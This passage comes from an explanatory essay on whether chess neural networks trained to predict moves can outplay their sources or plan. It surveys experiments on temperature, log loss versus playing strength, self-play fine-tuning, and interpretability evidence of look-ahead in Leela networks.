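over the test questions is above zero. In the chess example, the endgame player's advantage in endgames is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in reward and also 0.8 in share, so the product is 0.64. The same holds for the other player in middlegames. If both supplied equal shares everywhere, the product would be zero.

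In the experiment, a model trained on the writing of experts who each knew only 1% of the facts could reach nearly perfect accuracy, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects. Selection does not require errors to be independent, so it is useful where non-experts share misconceptions.

Some selection probably happens in chess, too. Players who know an opening well tend to play it more often, so they supply more of the moves in its positions. The earlier moves of a game also indicate how strong the players are. Karvonen reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that his network learned to estimate the players' skill because this helped it predict the next character. When he added a pattern representing high skill to the network's internal activity, its win rate rose by a factor of up to 2.6. A network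 like this can predict stronger moves when the game so far looks strong, so it does not fit the theory's assumption that all players are weighted equally.

**Generalisation** means answering questions that no single expert could answer. If one expert knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer won, a model could combine the two facts to say which award the film's writer won. Abreu and colleagues gave a larger, billion-parameter model 80,000 examples of two-step facts in which one expert knew both steps. They then tested it on questions that required two experts' knowledge.

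The model answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple method based on how often words occur together. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%. When it could write down the intermediate answer first, it got over 60% right. But the researchers point out that this turns the problem back into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

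This gap matters for the argument about planning because working out the consequences of a chess move also requires combining steps. The best move depends on the best reply and the best answer to that. A network that picks a move in a single pass cannot write down the intermediate positions. The comparison is loose, because recalling two facts is different from calculating a variation. Even so, the results show that success at denoising or selection is weak evidence of how well a network can combine steps that nobody in its data combined. Abreu and colleagues also say that their scheme leaves out what they call skill discovery.

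*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes two ways a model can outperform humans. It can have a lower average error than the best single human, or it can do better on each question than whichever human is best at that question. Cunningham argues that removing noise and combining specialists can achieve the first but not the second. ChessFormer 1000 appears to have achieved the first. Voting could not give it the second, because the winning move is always one that some of the players would already play.

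### What the network supplies and what the rule adds

A lower temperature makes ChessFormer a better player but a worse predictor of the people in its data. In the example with three different mistakes, the log loss is 1.92 bits at temperature 1. At 0.5, the model plays the good move more often, but its log loss rises to 2.01 bits. At 0.1, it almost always plays the good move, and its log loss is about 6 bits because it gives almost no probability to the mistakes that the players make 60% of the time.

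The training objective does not lead the network to always play its most probable move. Someone has to add that rule after training. The rule contains no chess knowledge, and it would also make play worse where the players tend to make the same mistake.

A defender of the prediction argument could reply that the rule is trivial and that the network did the difficult part. That is fair about outplaying the imitated players, because the network's predictions already contained the information that identified the good move, and lowering the temperature only used it.

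Work on Maia-2 also suggests that a network imitating weak players can contain more useful information than its moves show. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers' average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating setting.

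The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into move probabilities. For ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The evidence is indirect, though, because Maia-2 was trained on games by players of all levels, and its knowledge could have come from the strong ones. Jiao and colleagues also used the best moves as training targets for the new last layer, whereas lowering the temperature requires no correct answers. Repeating the experiment with ChessFormer 1000 would be more informative, because that network was never trained on strong players' games.

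None of this shows that ChessFormer can plan. Zhang and colleagues say that the effect they studied removes errors and gives no evidence that a model can find new solutions beyond a human expert's ability, or that a low temperature leads to new abstract reasoning.

The effect has also not yet appeared among strong players. Li and Jiang's final network, with 120 million parameters, reached a rating of 2570 in Lichess bullet without search. This is well above Allie's blitz rating of 2260, though bullet and blitz are rated separately and the training data also included puzzles. But some players in the network's data had ratings as high as 2800, so it did not surpass the best players it learned from.

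Strong players make fewer careless mistakes, so a vote has less to correct. Many of their remaining mistakes come in positions where the right move depends on a long calculation. If everyone in the data misses such a move, it gets no votes, and lowering the temperature only makes the network more likely to miss it.

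## Why better prediction need not mean stronger play

Lowering the temperature made ChessFormer play better but predict worse, though it changed only how the program used an already trained network. The compression argument is about training. If a lower log loss reflects better understanding, as Hutter holds, then the network with the lower loss should be the stronger player when two networks are trained to predict an expert's moves.

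### A better compressor that misses the decisive move

Suppose an expert wins a game in 40 moves, and only one of those moves is decisive. Two networks predict the expert's moves with these probabilities:

| | Each of 39 routine moves | The decisive move | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.50 (39.0 bits in all) | 0.01 (6.6 bits) | 45.6 bits |
| Predictor B | 0.40 (51.6 bits in all) | 0.90 (0.2 bits) | 51.7 bits |

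Suppose each network ranks the expert's move first whenever it gives that move a probability of 0.40 or more, and always plays its top choice. B then repeats all 40 of the expert's moves, while A repeats 39 and misses the decisive one. Yet A compresses the game into 6 fewer bits than B, and it would still use fewer bits if it gave the decisive move a probability of only 1 in 6,000.

One reason is that log loss gives every move the same weight, although a single position can decide a game. The other is that A lowers its loss by being more confident in moves it would play anyway. Raising the probability of a routine move from 0.40 to 0.50 lowers the loss by 0.32 bits, even though the move was already the top choice. Over 39 moves the reduction is 12.6 bits, nearly twice the amount by which A's loss exceeds B's on the decisive move.

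Better prediction and stronger play stop conflicting when the loss is low enough. If a network's top choice differs from the expert's move, it gave the expert's move a probability of at most 0.5, which adds at least 1 bit to the loss. A network with a total loss below 5 bits over a whole game can therefore differ from the expert at most four times, and one with a total below 1 bit always picks the expert's move. This extends Arbital's point that predicting Deep Blue's moves exactly would let you play as well as Deep Blue. But the bound guarantees nothing for a network whose loss averages more than 1 bit per move, and Maia-2's averages about 2 on human games.

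The same problem arises outside games. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems that learn to predict what their actions will do and then use the predictions to choose actions. They found that better one-step predictions did not always go with better control, because a model can be accurate overall and wrong where the task requires accuracy. They tried to reduce the mismatch by weighting some training examples more heavily. In the chess example, counting the decisive move twice would put B ahead, but someone would first have to identify that move, which in chess usually takes a search.

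### What the network predicts

Ruoss and colleagues compared their three prediction targets in networks of 9 million parameters. They first trained all three networks on the same games, which gave the action-value network about 30 times as many examples as the others. They then repeated the comparison with 40 million examples each. The ratings below are relative to behavioural cloning, and the last two columns come from the networks trained on the same games.

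| Target | Rating, same number of examples | Rating, same games | Puzzle accuracy | Picks Stockfish's top move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's preferred move (behavioural cloning) | 0 | 0 | 65.7% | 56.7% |
| State values | +264 | +257 | 77.5% | 58.5% |
| Action values | +252 | +492 | 83.3% | 63.0% |

With equal numbers of examples, both value players finished about 250 points ahead of behavioural cloning, which corresponds to an expected score of 81%.

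The state-value network picked Stockfish's top move only slightly more often than the behavioural-cloning network did, so most of its advantage probably came from positions where both missed that move. A network trained on values learns roughly how much each mistake worsens the position, information that behavioural-cloning labels do not include, so its mistakes should be less serious. Consistent with this explanation, the state-value network's ranking of all the legal moves was closer to Stockfish's, scoring 0.215 against the behavioural-cloning network's 0.116 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that labels covering all of Stockfish's moves, instead of only the best one, would close most of the gap in strength, but they did not test this.

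The labels may not explain the whole gap, because the value players also compute far more per move. When Monroe and colleagues had Leela-CF play the move with the best value one move ahead instead of the move it rated most probable, its rating rose by 92 points with no change to the network.

The experiment shows that the choice of target can improve play more than a large increase in model size. In the main DeepMind tournament, the networks with 9 million and 136 million parameters differed by about 250 points. The experiment doesn't compare a lower loss with a higher one, however, because losses on win percentages and on moves are measured on different scales.

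### How often each position counts

A program that compresses an archive of 10 million games has to encode White's first move 10 million times. Predicting the opening slightly better saves a lot of space, while a better prediction for a position that occurs once saves a few bits at most. The training objective that matches compression therefore weights each position by how often it occurs.

A small network's puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9% when Ruoss and colleagues weighted positions by how often they occurred in the games instead of counting each one once. This suggests that the weighting suited to compressing a game record is poor for learning to play. The researchers think counting each position once helps because the network sees more varied positions.

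The result is limited evidence about compression, partly because the network predicted Stockfish's values rather than the moves in the record. The share of positions in which it picked Stockfish's top move also fell, from 63.0% to 48.2%, but the test set, like the training data of only one of the two networks, had no duplicates. The network trained with duplicates might have predicted better on positions at their natural frequency. The puzzles are a fairer test, but they also contain few openings, and the two networks did not play each other.

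The size of the drop is also hard to explain. A million games gave about 55 distinct positions per game, and the much smaller test set, which had fewer repeats to remove, gave 63. This suggests repeats make up perhaps an eighth to a fifth of the positions in a natural sample. It isn't obvious why replacing that share of the training data with repeats should lower puzzle accuracy by 33 points, so someone should repeat the experiment before relying on the exact figure.

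Other board games provide independent evidence that training can favor common positions over important ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that AlphaZero agents reduce their loss on the most frequent positions first. This is usually harmless, but in some games, positions from the end of the game are unusually common. In those games, larger networks learned these less important positions at the expense of important early ones. These also tended to be the games in which larger networks did not play better.

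### Training an imitator to win

Miłosz and colleagues started with Leela-CF, a strong predictor, and trained it on results. Leela-CF had learned to predict how a search divides its visits among the moves, which is only an approximate guide to the best move for a player that will not search. The researchers also had a hint that the network could do better, because Sandmann and colleagues had found that a related Leela network sometimes ranks the winning move first partway through its layers but then outputs a safer one.

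Leela-CF played 1,024 games against itself in parallel, drawing each move from its policy without search. After every move, the training program compared the network's evaluations before and after it:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *V*(*s′*)) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s′* is the position after move *a*, and *V* is the expected score of the side to move, with a draw counting as half a win. If a player's expected score was 0.50 and the opponent's is 0.40 after the move, the player's is now 0.60, so *A* is 0.10. Training makes a move more probable if *A* is positive and less probable if it is negative. At the end of a game, the real result replaces the estimate.

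This kind of training can reinforce an early favourite until the network stops trying anything else. Without a safeguard, the network ended up giving 99.9% of the probability to a single sequence of four moves, two by each side, from the starting position. Miłosz and colleagues prevented this with a penalty for moving away from the original policy π₀:

β · Σₐ π₀(*a* | *s*) log [π₀(*a* | *s*) / π(*a* | *s*)]

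The sum is the extra log loss that the new policy π would have, compared with π₀, when predicting moves drawn from π₀. Training therefore rewarded the network for winning but penalized it for getting worse at predicting the moves of its earlier policy.

Suppose the original policy gives the pawn grab a probability of 0.7 and the quiet move 0.3. If the new policy cuts the quiet move to 0.01, the sum is 1.1 bits. If it cuts it to 0.0001, the sum is 3.1 bits, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The more common version of the penalty swaps the two policies. It gives 0.45 and 0.51 bits and never goes much higher, so the network could abandon the quiet move with little penalty. The paper's version keeps such moves from disappearing before training can show that they win.

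The weight β on the penalty sets the balance between winning and predicting. With no penalty, the network failed 5.9% of 100,000 puzzles, compared with 6.2% for the original network. With β at 0.01, it failed 5.1%. With β at 1, it failed 5.9% again, because the penalty kept it too close to its original policy.

Miłosz and colleagues also tried the standard safeguard, a bonus for spreading probability over all legal moves, and trained another copy directly on puzzle solutions. The table compares these versions after 2,000 training steps each. The log loss is for the whole winning line of a typical puzzle and is converted from the probabilities in the paper.

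| Further training | Puzzle accuracy | Log loss on the solution | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 93.9% | 0.60 bits | 0 |
| Self-play, no safeguard | 94.1% | 0.90 bits | +10 |
| Self-play, penalty towards the original policy | 94.9% | 0.40 bits | +12 |
| Self-play, bonus for spreading probability | 94.9% | 2.17 bits | −6 |
| Puzzle solutions, no self-play | 96.8% | not reported | −258 |

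Each rating comes from one training run and has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. All three self-play versions shown sampled moves at a lower temperature when the predicted result was more certain. The version mentioned earlier that gained 17 points kept the temperature fixed. With the penalty, accuracy on mates in four also rose, from 77% to 81%. So the network became clearly better at tactics, while its playing strength held steady or rose slightly.

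The third column shows the conflict between predictors A and B in real networks. The version with the spreading bonus solved more puzzles than the original, although its log loss on the solutions was more than three times as high. The bonus flattened its probabilities without changing most of its top choices. On mates in one, it still picked a mating move more than 99.9% of the time but typically gave mate a probability of only about 0.4.

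The probabilities a network gives to moves below its top choice can still be useful. The version with the penalty learned to find the winning move in about 41% of the failed positions where the original network had given that move a probability above 0.3. It found the winning move in none of the 390 failed positions where that probability was below 0.05. Search also uses these probabilities to decide which moves to try. A lower log loss can therefore help with later training or search even when it doesn't change how the network plays now.

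### Better at puzzles and weaker at chess

The clearest example is the copy trained on puzzle solutions. Miłosz and colleagues kept the test puzzles out of its training data, so its accuracy reflects improvement on new positions. It failed about half as many puzzles as the original network, a larger gain than any self-play version made. But in 1,000 games against the original, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

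The researchers blame distribution shift, because the training positions came from a fixed set of puzzles instead of the network's own games. Every puzzle has a strong move, but many positions in a game call for a quiet one. A network trained only on puzzles may play for tactics that aren't there, or lose some of its earlier skill in quiet positions. The match results are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

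This result shows that we cannot infer a stronger player from better prediction of the hard moves without checking the easy ones. The puzzle-trained network probably predicts ordinary moves worse than the original did, so its log loss over whole games may well have risen. The result therefore does not show that a lower log loss over whole games can make a player weaker.

A network can also play much worse while still solving most puzzles. When Miłosz and colleagues set the spreading bonus far too high, the network still solved 83% of a 10,000-puzzle set but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original network.

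### Where lower loss and stronger play go together

Despite these exceptions, loss and strength usually improve together when researchers improve one kind of network without changing the task. Monroe and colleagues trained three networks of about 4 million parameters on the same Leela games, changing only how the networks represented the geometry of the board.

| Board geometry | Policy loss | Puzzle accuracy | Relative rating |
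|---|---|---|---|
| A learned encoding for each square | 0.363 | 61.0% | 0 |
| Fixed relations between squares | 0.346 | 63.2% | +40 |
| Relations that adapt to the position | 0.330 | 64.2% | +83 |

A 9% reduction in policy loss accompanied a gain of 83 rating points. A fourth network, with the adaptive design but only 2.5 million parameters, had a loss of 0.360 and a rating of −4, both about the same as the first network's.

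Increasing a network's size has a similar effect. The larger networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained were stronger and had lower losses on new positions, except where they had too little data and overfitted. The early Go networks showed the same trend.

The link probably holds in these cases because a better network of the same kind improves on routine and decisive moves alike. Log loss also penalises serious misses heavily. Predictor A's loss on the decisive move is 6.6 bits, as much as on six or seven routine moves combined, so training strongly favours correcting that mistake eventually. Once the routine moves are about as predictable as they can be, any further reduction in loss has to come from the hard ones. That point comes at a low loss with an engine's labels, because the engine is fairly consistent, but much earlier with human moves, of which even Maia-3 matches only 57.1%.

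Comparisons between different kinds of network are less reliable. In Monroe and colleagues' tournament, DeepMind's smallest network solved 86.2% of the puzzles and had a rating of 2044. An older Leela network, playing its most probable move, solved 82.1% but had a rating of 2096. The ratings are close enough that their order could be chance, but DeepMind's lead of about four percentage points on puzzles did not produce a higher rating in games.

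Log loss is a reasonable guide to strength among networks that share a design, a prediction target, a mix of positions and a way of choosing moves. Self-play training breaks one of these conditions, because the positions and labels change as the network improves. Braun therefore uses the training loss to measure how well the network fits its stored games, and matches against Stockfish to measure its strength. The network plays each opening twice, once with each colour, and plays some matches with search and others without. A change that lowers the loss counts as an improvement only if it also produces a stronger player in the training time available.

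## Whether the network looks ahead inside a single pass

Log loss and match results measure only a network's output, so they cannot distinguish a network that works out where a move leads from one that recognises the kind of position in which such moves win, as long as both play the same move. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the computation inside the network that turns the board into move probabilities.

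Suppose White can give up a knight on g6 with check. Black has to take it with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. On the pattern hypothesis, a network plays the knight move because knight sacrifices near a boxed-in king often won in its training data. On the look-ahead hypothesis, the network plays it because it represents the rook's later move to h4.

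The pattern hypothesis predicts that h4 has no special role in the choice, and that success depends mainly on how common the pattern is. The look-ahead hypothesis predicts that the rook move can be found inside the network before anyone plays it, and that damaging this information makes the network less likely to sacrifice the knight. It also predicts that the network will do worse on long lines, because every extra step takes computation. A network could do both, using look-ahead only in some positions.

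### Probing and patching

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Leela's transformers keep a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates all the lists. Within a layer, components called attention heads move information between squares, and a feed-forward part then processes each square by itself. Because each square has its own list, researchers can examine what the network stores in the list for a particular square, such as h4.

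Probing means training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the network's activations, such as where a later move will land. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain that information in a readable form, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have learned to solve the task itself, so researchers usually train another probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

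Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information stored in particular activations to choose its move. Researchers take a position with a combination that begins with a knight sacrifice, and a corrupted version in which a small change makes the combination fail. They run the network on both, then run it on the original again with the activations for one square in one layer copied from the corrupted run. If the sacrifice becomes much less probable, the network's choice depended on information in the activations they replaced.

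### The square of a later move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied both methods to T82, a 15-layer Leela network that learned to predict the results of searches. To find positions that are hard to solve by simple heuristics, they filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles using T82 and a tiny Leela network of 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if T82 gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%, while the tiny network gave each of them at most 10% and gave the opponent's reply a high probability. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

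The researchers chose the corrupted positions in a similar way. For each one, they considered a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and picked one that cut T82's probability for the right move to below 10% but had little effect on the tiny network.

Patching the square where the solver's follow-up would land, h4 in the example, in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 1.88 on average. That would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most damaging of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the one they had changed and the one where the first move lands. The average reduction there was 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

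The square where patching has the largest effect also changes from layer to layer. In the early layers, patching does the most damage on the square that differs between the two positions. In the middle layers, the follow-up move's square becomes important, and near the end, the first move's square matters most.

One attention head seems to make the last transfer. Its 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, control how much information moves from one square to another. The researchers zeroed only the weight that controls how much moves from the follow-up's square to the first move's square. This lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together.

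Other heads connect squares according to how a knight, bishop or rook moves. If the follow-up is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. When the researchers stopped the relevant heads from using information from that square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose solutions went beyond the follow-up.

A probe given the first move's landing square correctly predicted the follow-up move's landing square in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe had only 15% accuracy on a network with random weights.

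These results rule out the simplest form of the pattern hypothesis, in which the network evaluates the knight move from how the area around g6 looks, but not a richer pattern that includes the follow-up. A network could have learned to associate a knight sacrifice on g6 with a rook that can reach h4, and to store "mating square" on h4 as a feature of the present position. The tiny network's failure shows that the puzzles are too hard for a network with 390,000 parameters, but T82 has about 109 million and could hold many more patterns.

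The evidence for look-ahead is weaker for the opponent's reply. Patching the square where the reply lands had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where the reply and the first move landed on different squares. A search has to consider the reply, because the value of a move depends on the opponent's best answer. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter, which is plausible given how they filtered the puzzles.

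The researchers also state the limits of their finding. They do not know what algorithm T82 uses, they examined a single line of play and not whether the network compares several, and they deliberately chose unusual positions. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the larger set they selected from. The effects were weaker in the puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

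### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis of the same network to the solver's third and fourth moves. He sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and analysed every group with more than 50 puzzles.

Patching the third move's square usually affected the choice of the first move. The effect was strong when the opponent had just captured on the square of the solver's previous move, and almost absent when the opponent's last move landed on the same square as the solver's third. For the fourth move, six plies after the first (a ply is one move by one side), the probe's accuracy was low but better than on a random network. Cruz thinks this is close to the limit of T82's look-ahead, though he had only about 2,200 puzzles with lines that long.

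The head that Jenner and colleagues found also carries information back from these later moves. It responds to the same arrangement of squares wherever it occurs in the line, as one would expect if the network can reuse one procedure at different depths. This is some of the better evidence against the view that the network stores separate patterns. But the same head does much more when the line ends in checkmate, and another head is more active when it does not. In puzzles where the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head mattered much.

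Cruz also examined whether T82 considers more than one line. He collected 609 positions in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. When he damaged the square of one move's follow-up, the other first move often became more likely. He takes this as evidence that the network weighs alternative lines.

The experiment shows that T82 can hold information about two follow-ups at once and that each one influences the choice. It doesn't establish that the layers compared the two lines, because a policy's probabilities have to add up to 1, so anything that lowers the score of one move raises the probability of its rival. Cruz says he cannot determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

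### Winning moves that the last layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues found that T82 often does not play the right move even when look-ahead finds it. They read a policy from every layer by skipping the layers after it and passing its activations straight to the part of the network that produces move probabilities. They then ran a tournament between the resulting players.

| Policy read after | Rating |
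|---|---|
| the input stage | 351 |
| 6 layers | 993 |
| 11 layers | 1082 |
| 12 layers | 1117 |
| 13 layers | 1356 |
| 14 layers | 1670 |
| all 15 layers | 2268 |

Half of the final rating appears only in the last three layers, which fits the finding that information about later moves reaches the first move's square late. But the ratings for earlier layers may be too low, because training did not require the middle layers to store their results in a form the output stage can read.

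The last layers improve play overall but also discard some correct answers. In the 8,648 puzzles mentioned earlier, T82 ranks the winning move first partway through its layers and then outputs a different move. These puzzles come from the same kind of filtering that Jenner and colleagues used. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of them, and T82 plays a quiet move instead in 68%. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

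A correct move could rank first in a middle layer by luck, or because that layer tends to rank checks and captures highly. In one puzzle that T82 solves, the winning knight check leads after seven layers, falls behind a bad queen check, recovers, falls behind a rook move and finishes first with 88%. So Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the puzzles T82 gets wrong. The follow-up move's square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the move in up to 79% of cases, compared with 90% when T82 solves the puzzle. T82 seems to look ahead on these puzzles too, even though its final choice doesn't reflect it.

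They attribute this to a general preference for safe play that the last layers apply. To test this explanation, they used measures such as king safety from an old version of Stockfish to find a direction in the activations that makes T82 favour safer moves. They then pushed the activations the opposite way just before the last layer. With less weight on the opponent's threats, T82 solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

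That figure is not decisive, because most of the solutions are sacrifices, and any push towards aggressive moves should help even if the network had not computed the solution. On DeepMind's 10,000 puzzles, the same push solved 62% of the puzzles that some layer had right but the output had wrong, and 34% of those that no layer had right. It raised overall accuracy from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it also caused 129 new failures. The difference between 62% and 34% is better evidence that T82 had computed solutions it did not play.

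T82's value output also suggests that the network had the information needed to choose the correct move. When the researchers compared the position after the correct move with the position after the move T82 chose, the value output was better for the correct move in 97% of the cases. This helps explain why Leela's networks play better when a program compares their values one move ahead than when it takes their most probable move.

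The pattern of finding and losing solutions also appeared in other Leela networks, but the causal tests were done only on T82. Those tests indicate that T82 contains something like look-ahead but does not reliably use it to choose moves.

### Tracing one decision through BT4

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to follow a whole decision instead of testing chosen squares. The researchers trained replacements for every layer of BT4. These replacements describe the network's activations as combinations of features, with only 30 active on a square at a time. Many features have a plausible chess meaning, such as "the opponent's rook covers this square". The researchers removed features one at a time to measure which ones affect a move's probability and which affect each other, then joined them into a map they call a reasoning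 pathway.

The researchers' main example is a mate in one. White's queen can mate by capturing on h7, where a bishop on d3 protects it, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. Some of the network's internal computation makes good chess sense. A feature that marks squares covered by Black's rook is inactive on h7, and when the researchers switched it on there, as if the rook defended the square, the mate's probability fell to 9.3%. Blocking three features that carry the bishop's influence from d3 to h7 lowered the probability from 28.8% to 23.4%.

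Then the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the mate, and the probability rose to 91.7%. Removing only the feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. They attribute the increase to an exaggerated concern with defence, similar to the safety preference in T82. A player that checked what follows the queen's capture would see checkmate with or without the g2 pawn, so in this position BT4 chose its move by balancing attacking and defensive features, not by looking one ply ahead.

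The same work bears on whether a network compares lines. For a sample of positions, the researchers listed the 100 features with the most influence on each of the two moves BT4 rated most probable. On average, the two lists shared 7% of their features, and only 1.6% when BT4 gave one move a much higher probability. BT4 apparently scores each candidate largely separately and compares them mainly at the output, where the scores turn into probabilities.

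Another example shows features for a rook's mating square feeding into an earlier knight sacrifice. It agrees with Jenner and colleagues, but the moves, knight to g6 and rook to h4, are the same as in their example, so it looks like the same position tested on a second network.

The method needs caution because the replacements account for at least 60% of the variation in each layer's output, but not all of it, and the feature names can be imprecise. The feature labelled as the opponent's queen threatening mate matched that description in 67% of the cases where it was active, and it was active in only 10% of the cases that matched. Only a handful of positions were traced, too few to show how often BT4 decides in this way.

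### How deep it can go

A chess engine that searches can follow a line further if it has more time, but a network making a single pass has a fixed number of layers. Each layer can process all the squares at once, and perhaps several candidate moves, but a step that depends on the result of another has to come later in the pass. To follow a line move by move, the network must compute the position after the first move before it can find the reply, and the reply before the follow-up. If each ply took two layers, 15 layers would cover at most seven plies, and fewer if some layers were needed to read the board or prepare the output.

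Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in their networks while holding the number of parameters constant, partly because extra layers could let a transformer carry out more steps of a search. Performance improved with depth up to about 8 layers and then levelled off. Further serial steps may have been of no use to what the networks had learned, but the deeper networks also had narrower layers, which may have cancelled a benefit from depth. Continued improvement would not have shown that the networks search either, because recognizing complex patterns also takes several layers.

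Forced mates give a more direct measure because their length is known. *Tracing the Thought* reports how many BT4 solved without search. The samples were 20,000 puzzles for each length up to mate in four, and 5,000 for mate in five. The last column is calculated from those results, assuming that a puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right, and that a mate in five becomes an ordinary mate in four once the solver has found the first move.

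| Mate in | Plies to mate | Solved | Implied accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 5 | 89.0% | 91.8% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| 5 | 9 | 70.7% | 91.1% |

Accuracy falls steadily as mates get longer. The look-ahead hypothesis predicts this, but the pattern hypothesis can also explain it if longer mates follow less familiar patterns. Much of the fall occurs because longer mates require the model to find more moves. On the assumptions above, accuracy on the first move is only about 6 to 10 points lower for a long mate than for a mate in two.

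There is no sudden drop at the depth where serial look-ahead might be expected to run out. A mate in five ends eight plies after the first move, and Cruz found at most a trace of moves that far ahead in T82. BT4 is stronger and may look further ahead, but it has 15 layers, the same as T82. It seems more likely that BT4 often picks the first move of a long mate because it leads to a kind of attack that usually succeeds, without representing the mate itself.

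The exact figures depend on the puzzles. Miłosz and colleagues say they retrained this same version of BT4. Its results on their puzzles, given earlier, agree with the table for mates in four but are about 13 points lower for mates in five. When they trained it through self-play without a safeguard, it became more likely to produce the solutions of short mates, but its typical probability of producing a full mate in five fell to 7% of its earlier value. If the network used one procedure for mates of different lengths, training should not have affected short and long mates so differently. However, a policy that becomes more confident in its top choices will look worse by this measure wherever those choices are wrong.

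### Networks trained on human moves

T82 and BT4 learned to predict how a search would distribute its visits, so training rewarded them for reproducing the results of looking ahead, often further than a person would. Looking ahead helps a network predict human moves only as far as the players looked ahead, and it may not help at all with weak players' moves. The findings about Leela may therefore not apply to Maia or Allie.

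The studies of human-move predictors described earlier investigated questions other than look-ahead. Karvonen's network reconstructs the present board from the list of moves. Jenner and colleagues call that orthogonal to their own question, because T82 receives the board as input and their finding concerns *future* moves. The classifiers that Jiao and colleagues trained on Maia-2 could detect threats to particular pieces. A threat involves what the opponent could do next, but it is also visible in the present position, so detecting one is weak evidence of look-ahead.

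Maia-3 would suit the missing experiment because it too has a separate list of activations for each square. Researchers could give it the puzzles that T82 solves, patch the activations on the follow-up move's square, and repeat the test with the rating input set low and high. If the patch affected Maia-3's output only at high ratings, that would be good evidence that the network had learned to look ahead from predicting strong players. If the patch had no effect even where Maia-3 found the right move, the look-ahead in T82 would probably come from its search-based training.

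### Planning as a process and as a behaviour

People who call these networks planners and people who call them pattern matchers could agree on every measurement above, because their disagreement is partly about what counts as planning.

Under a loose definition, a system plans if it represents what might follow its possible actions and chooses on that basis. T82 does this in some positions, because it represents its own later moves and they influence its choice. A stricter definition would also require it to represent the opponent's best replies and judge each line by where it ends, as minimax search does. The evidence that T82 does this is thin. Probes can detect traces of the replies, but patching has not shown that these traces affect its choice.

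One can also define planning by behaviour, as reliably choosing moves that only later play justifies, however the system finds them. By this definition, BT4 plans well on short mates and less well on long ones. A giant table of correct moves would plan perfectly, which many people would consider a reason to reject the definition. Its defenders can answer that nobody could build such a table for chess, so behaviour across enough new positions is still good evidence of an underlying process.

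When T82 finds the winning move in a puzzle and then discards it, it meets the definition based on process, at least in the loose sense, but not the one based on behaviour, because its final choice is wrong. The g2 pawn example suggests the reverse can also happen. BT4 finds almost every mate in one, but does not seem to do so by checking what follows the move.

Defenders of the argument from prediction claim that a predictor must compute what the expert computes. This is a claim about process, and T82 partly supports it. They also conclude that the predictor can plan in general, which is a claim about behaviour. Sandmann and colleagues' results show that this conclusion does not follow automatically, since a network can compute the expert's move and still play another. The behaviour has to be tested separately, above all in positions where the familiar move is wrong.

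## Where players without search fail

Chess960, also known as Fischer random chess, makes familiar moves misleading by shuffling the pieces before the game starts. The pieces behind White's pawns are placed in random order, and Black's mirror them. The bishops must start on opposite colours and the king must stand between the rooks, which leaves 960 starting positions. The pieces move as usual and the goal is still checkmate, so a player who relies on familiar arrangements should lose much more strength than one who works out the consequences of each move.

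### Unfamiliar positions

Ruoss and colleagues had their 9M network play Chess960 on Lichess. Against bots, it reached a rating of 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary blitz, and they concluded that the change from standard chess was too great for their models to handle. The size of the drop is uncertain because Lichess rates Chess960 in a separate pool. The researchers also tested only their smallest network.

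Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran a much broader set of tests in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. Their network has the same design and size as DeepMind's largest and was also trained on ChessBench positions, but it learned by behavioural cloning. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that only pawn promotion can produce, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. The network could choose illegal moves, so the researchers could test whether it had learned the rules.

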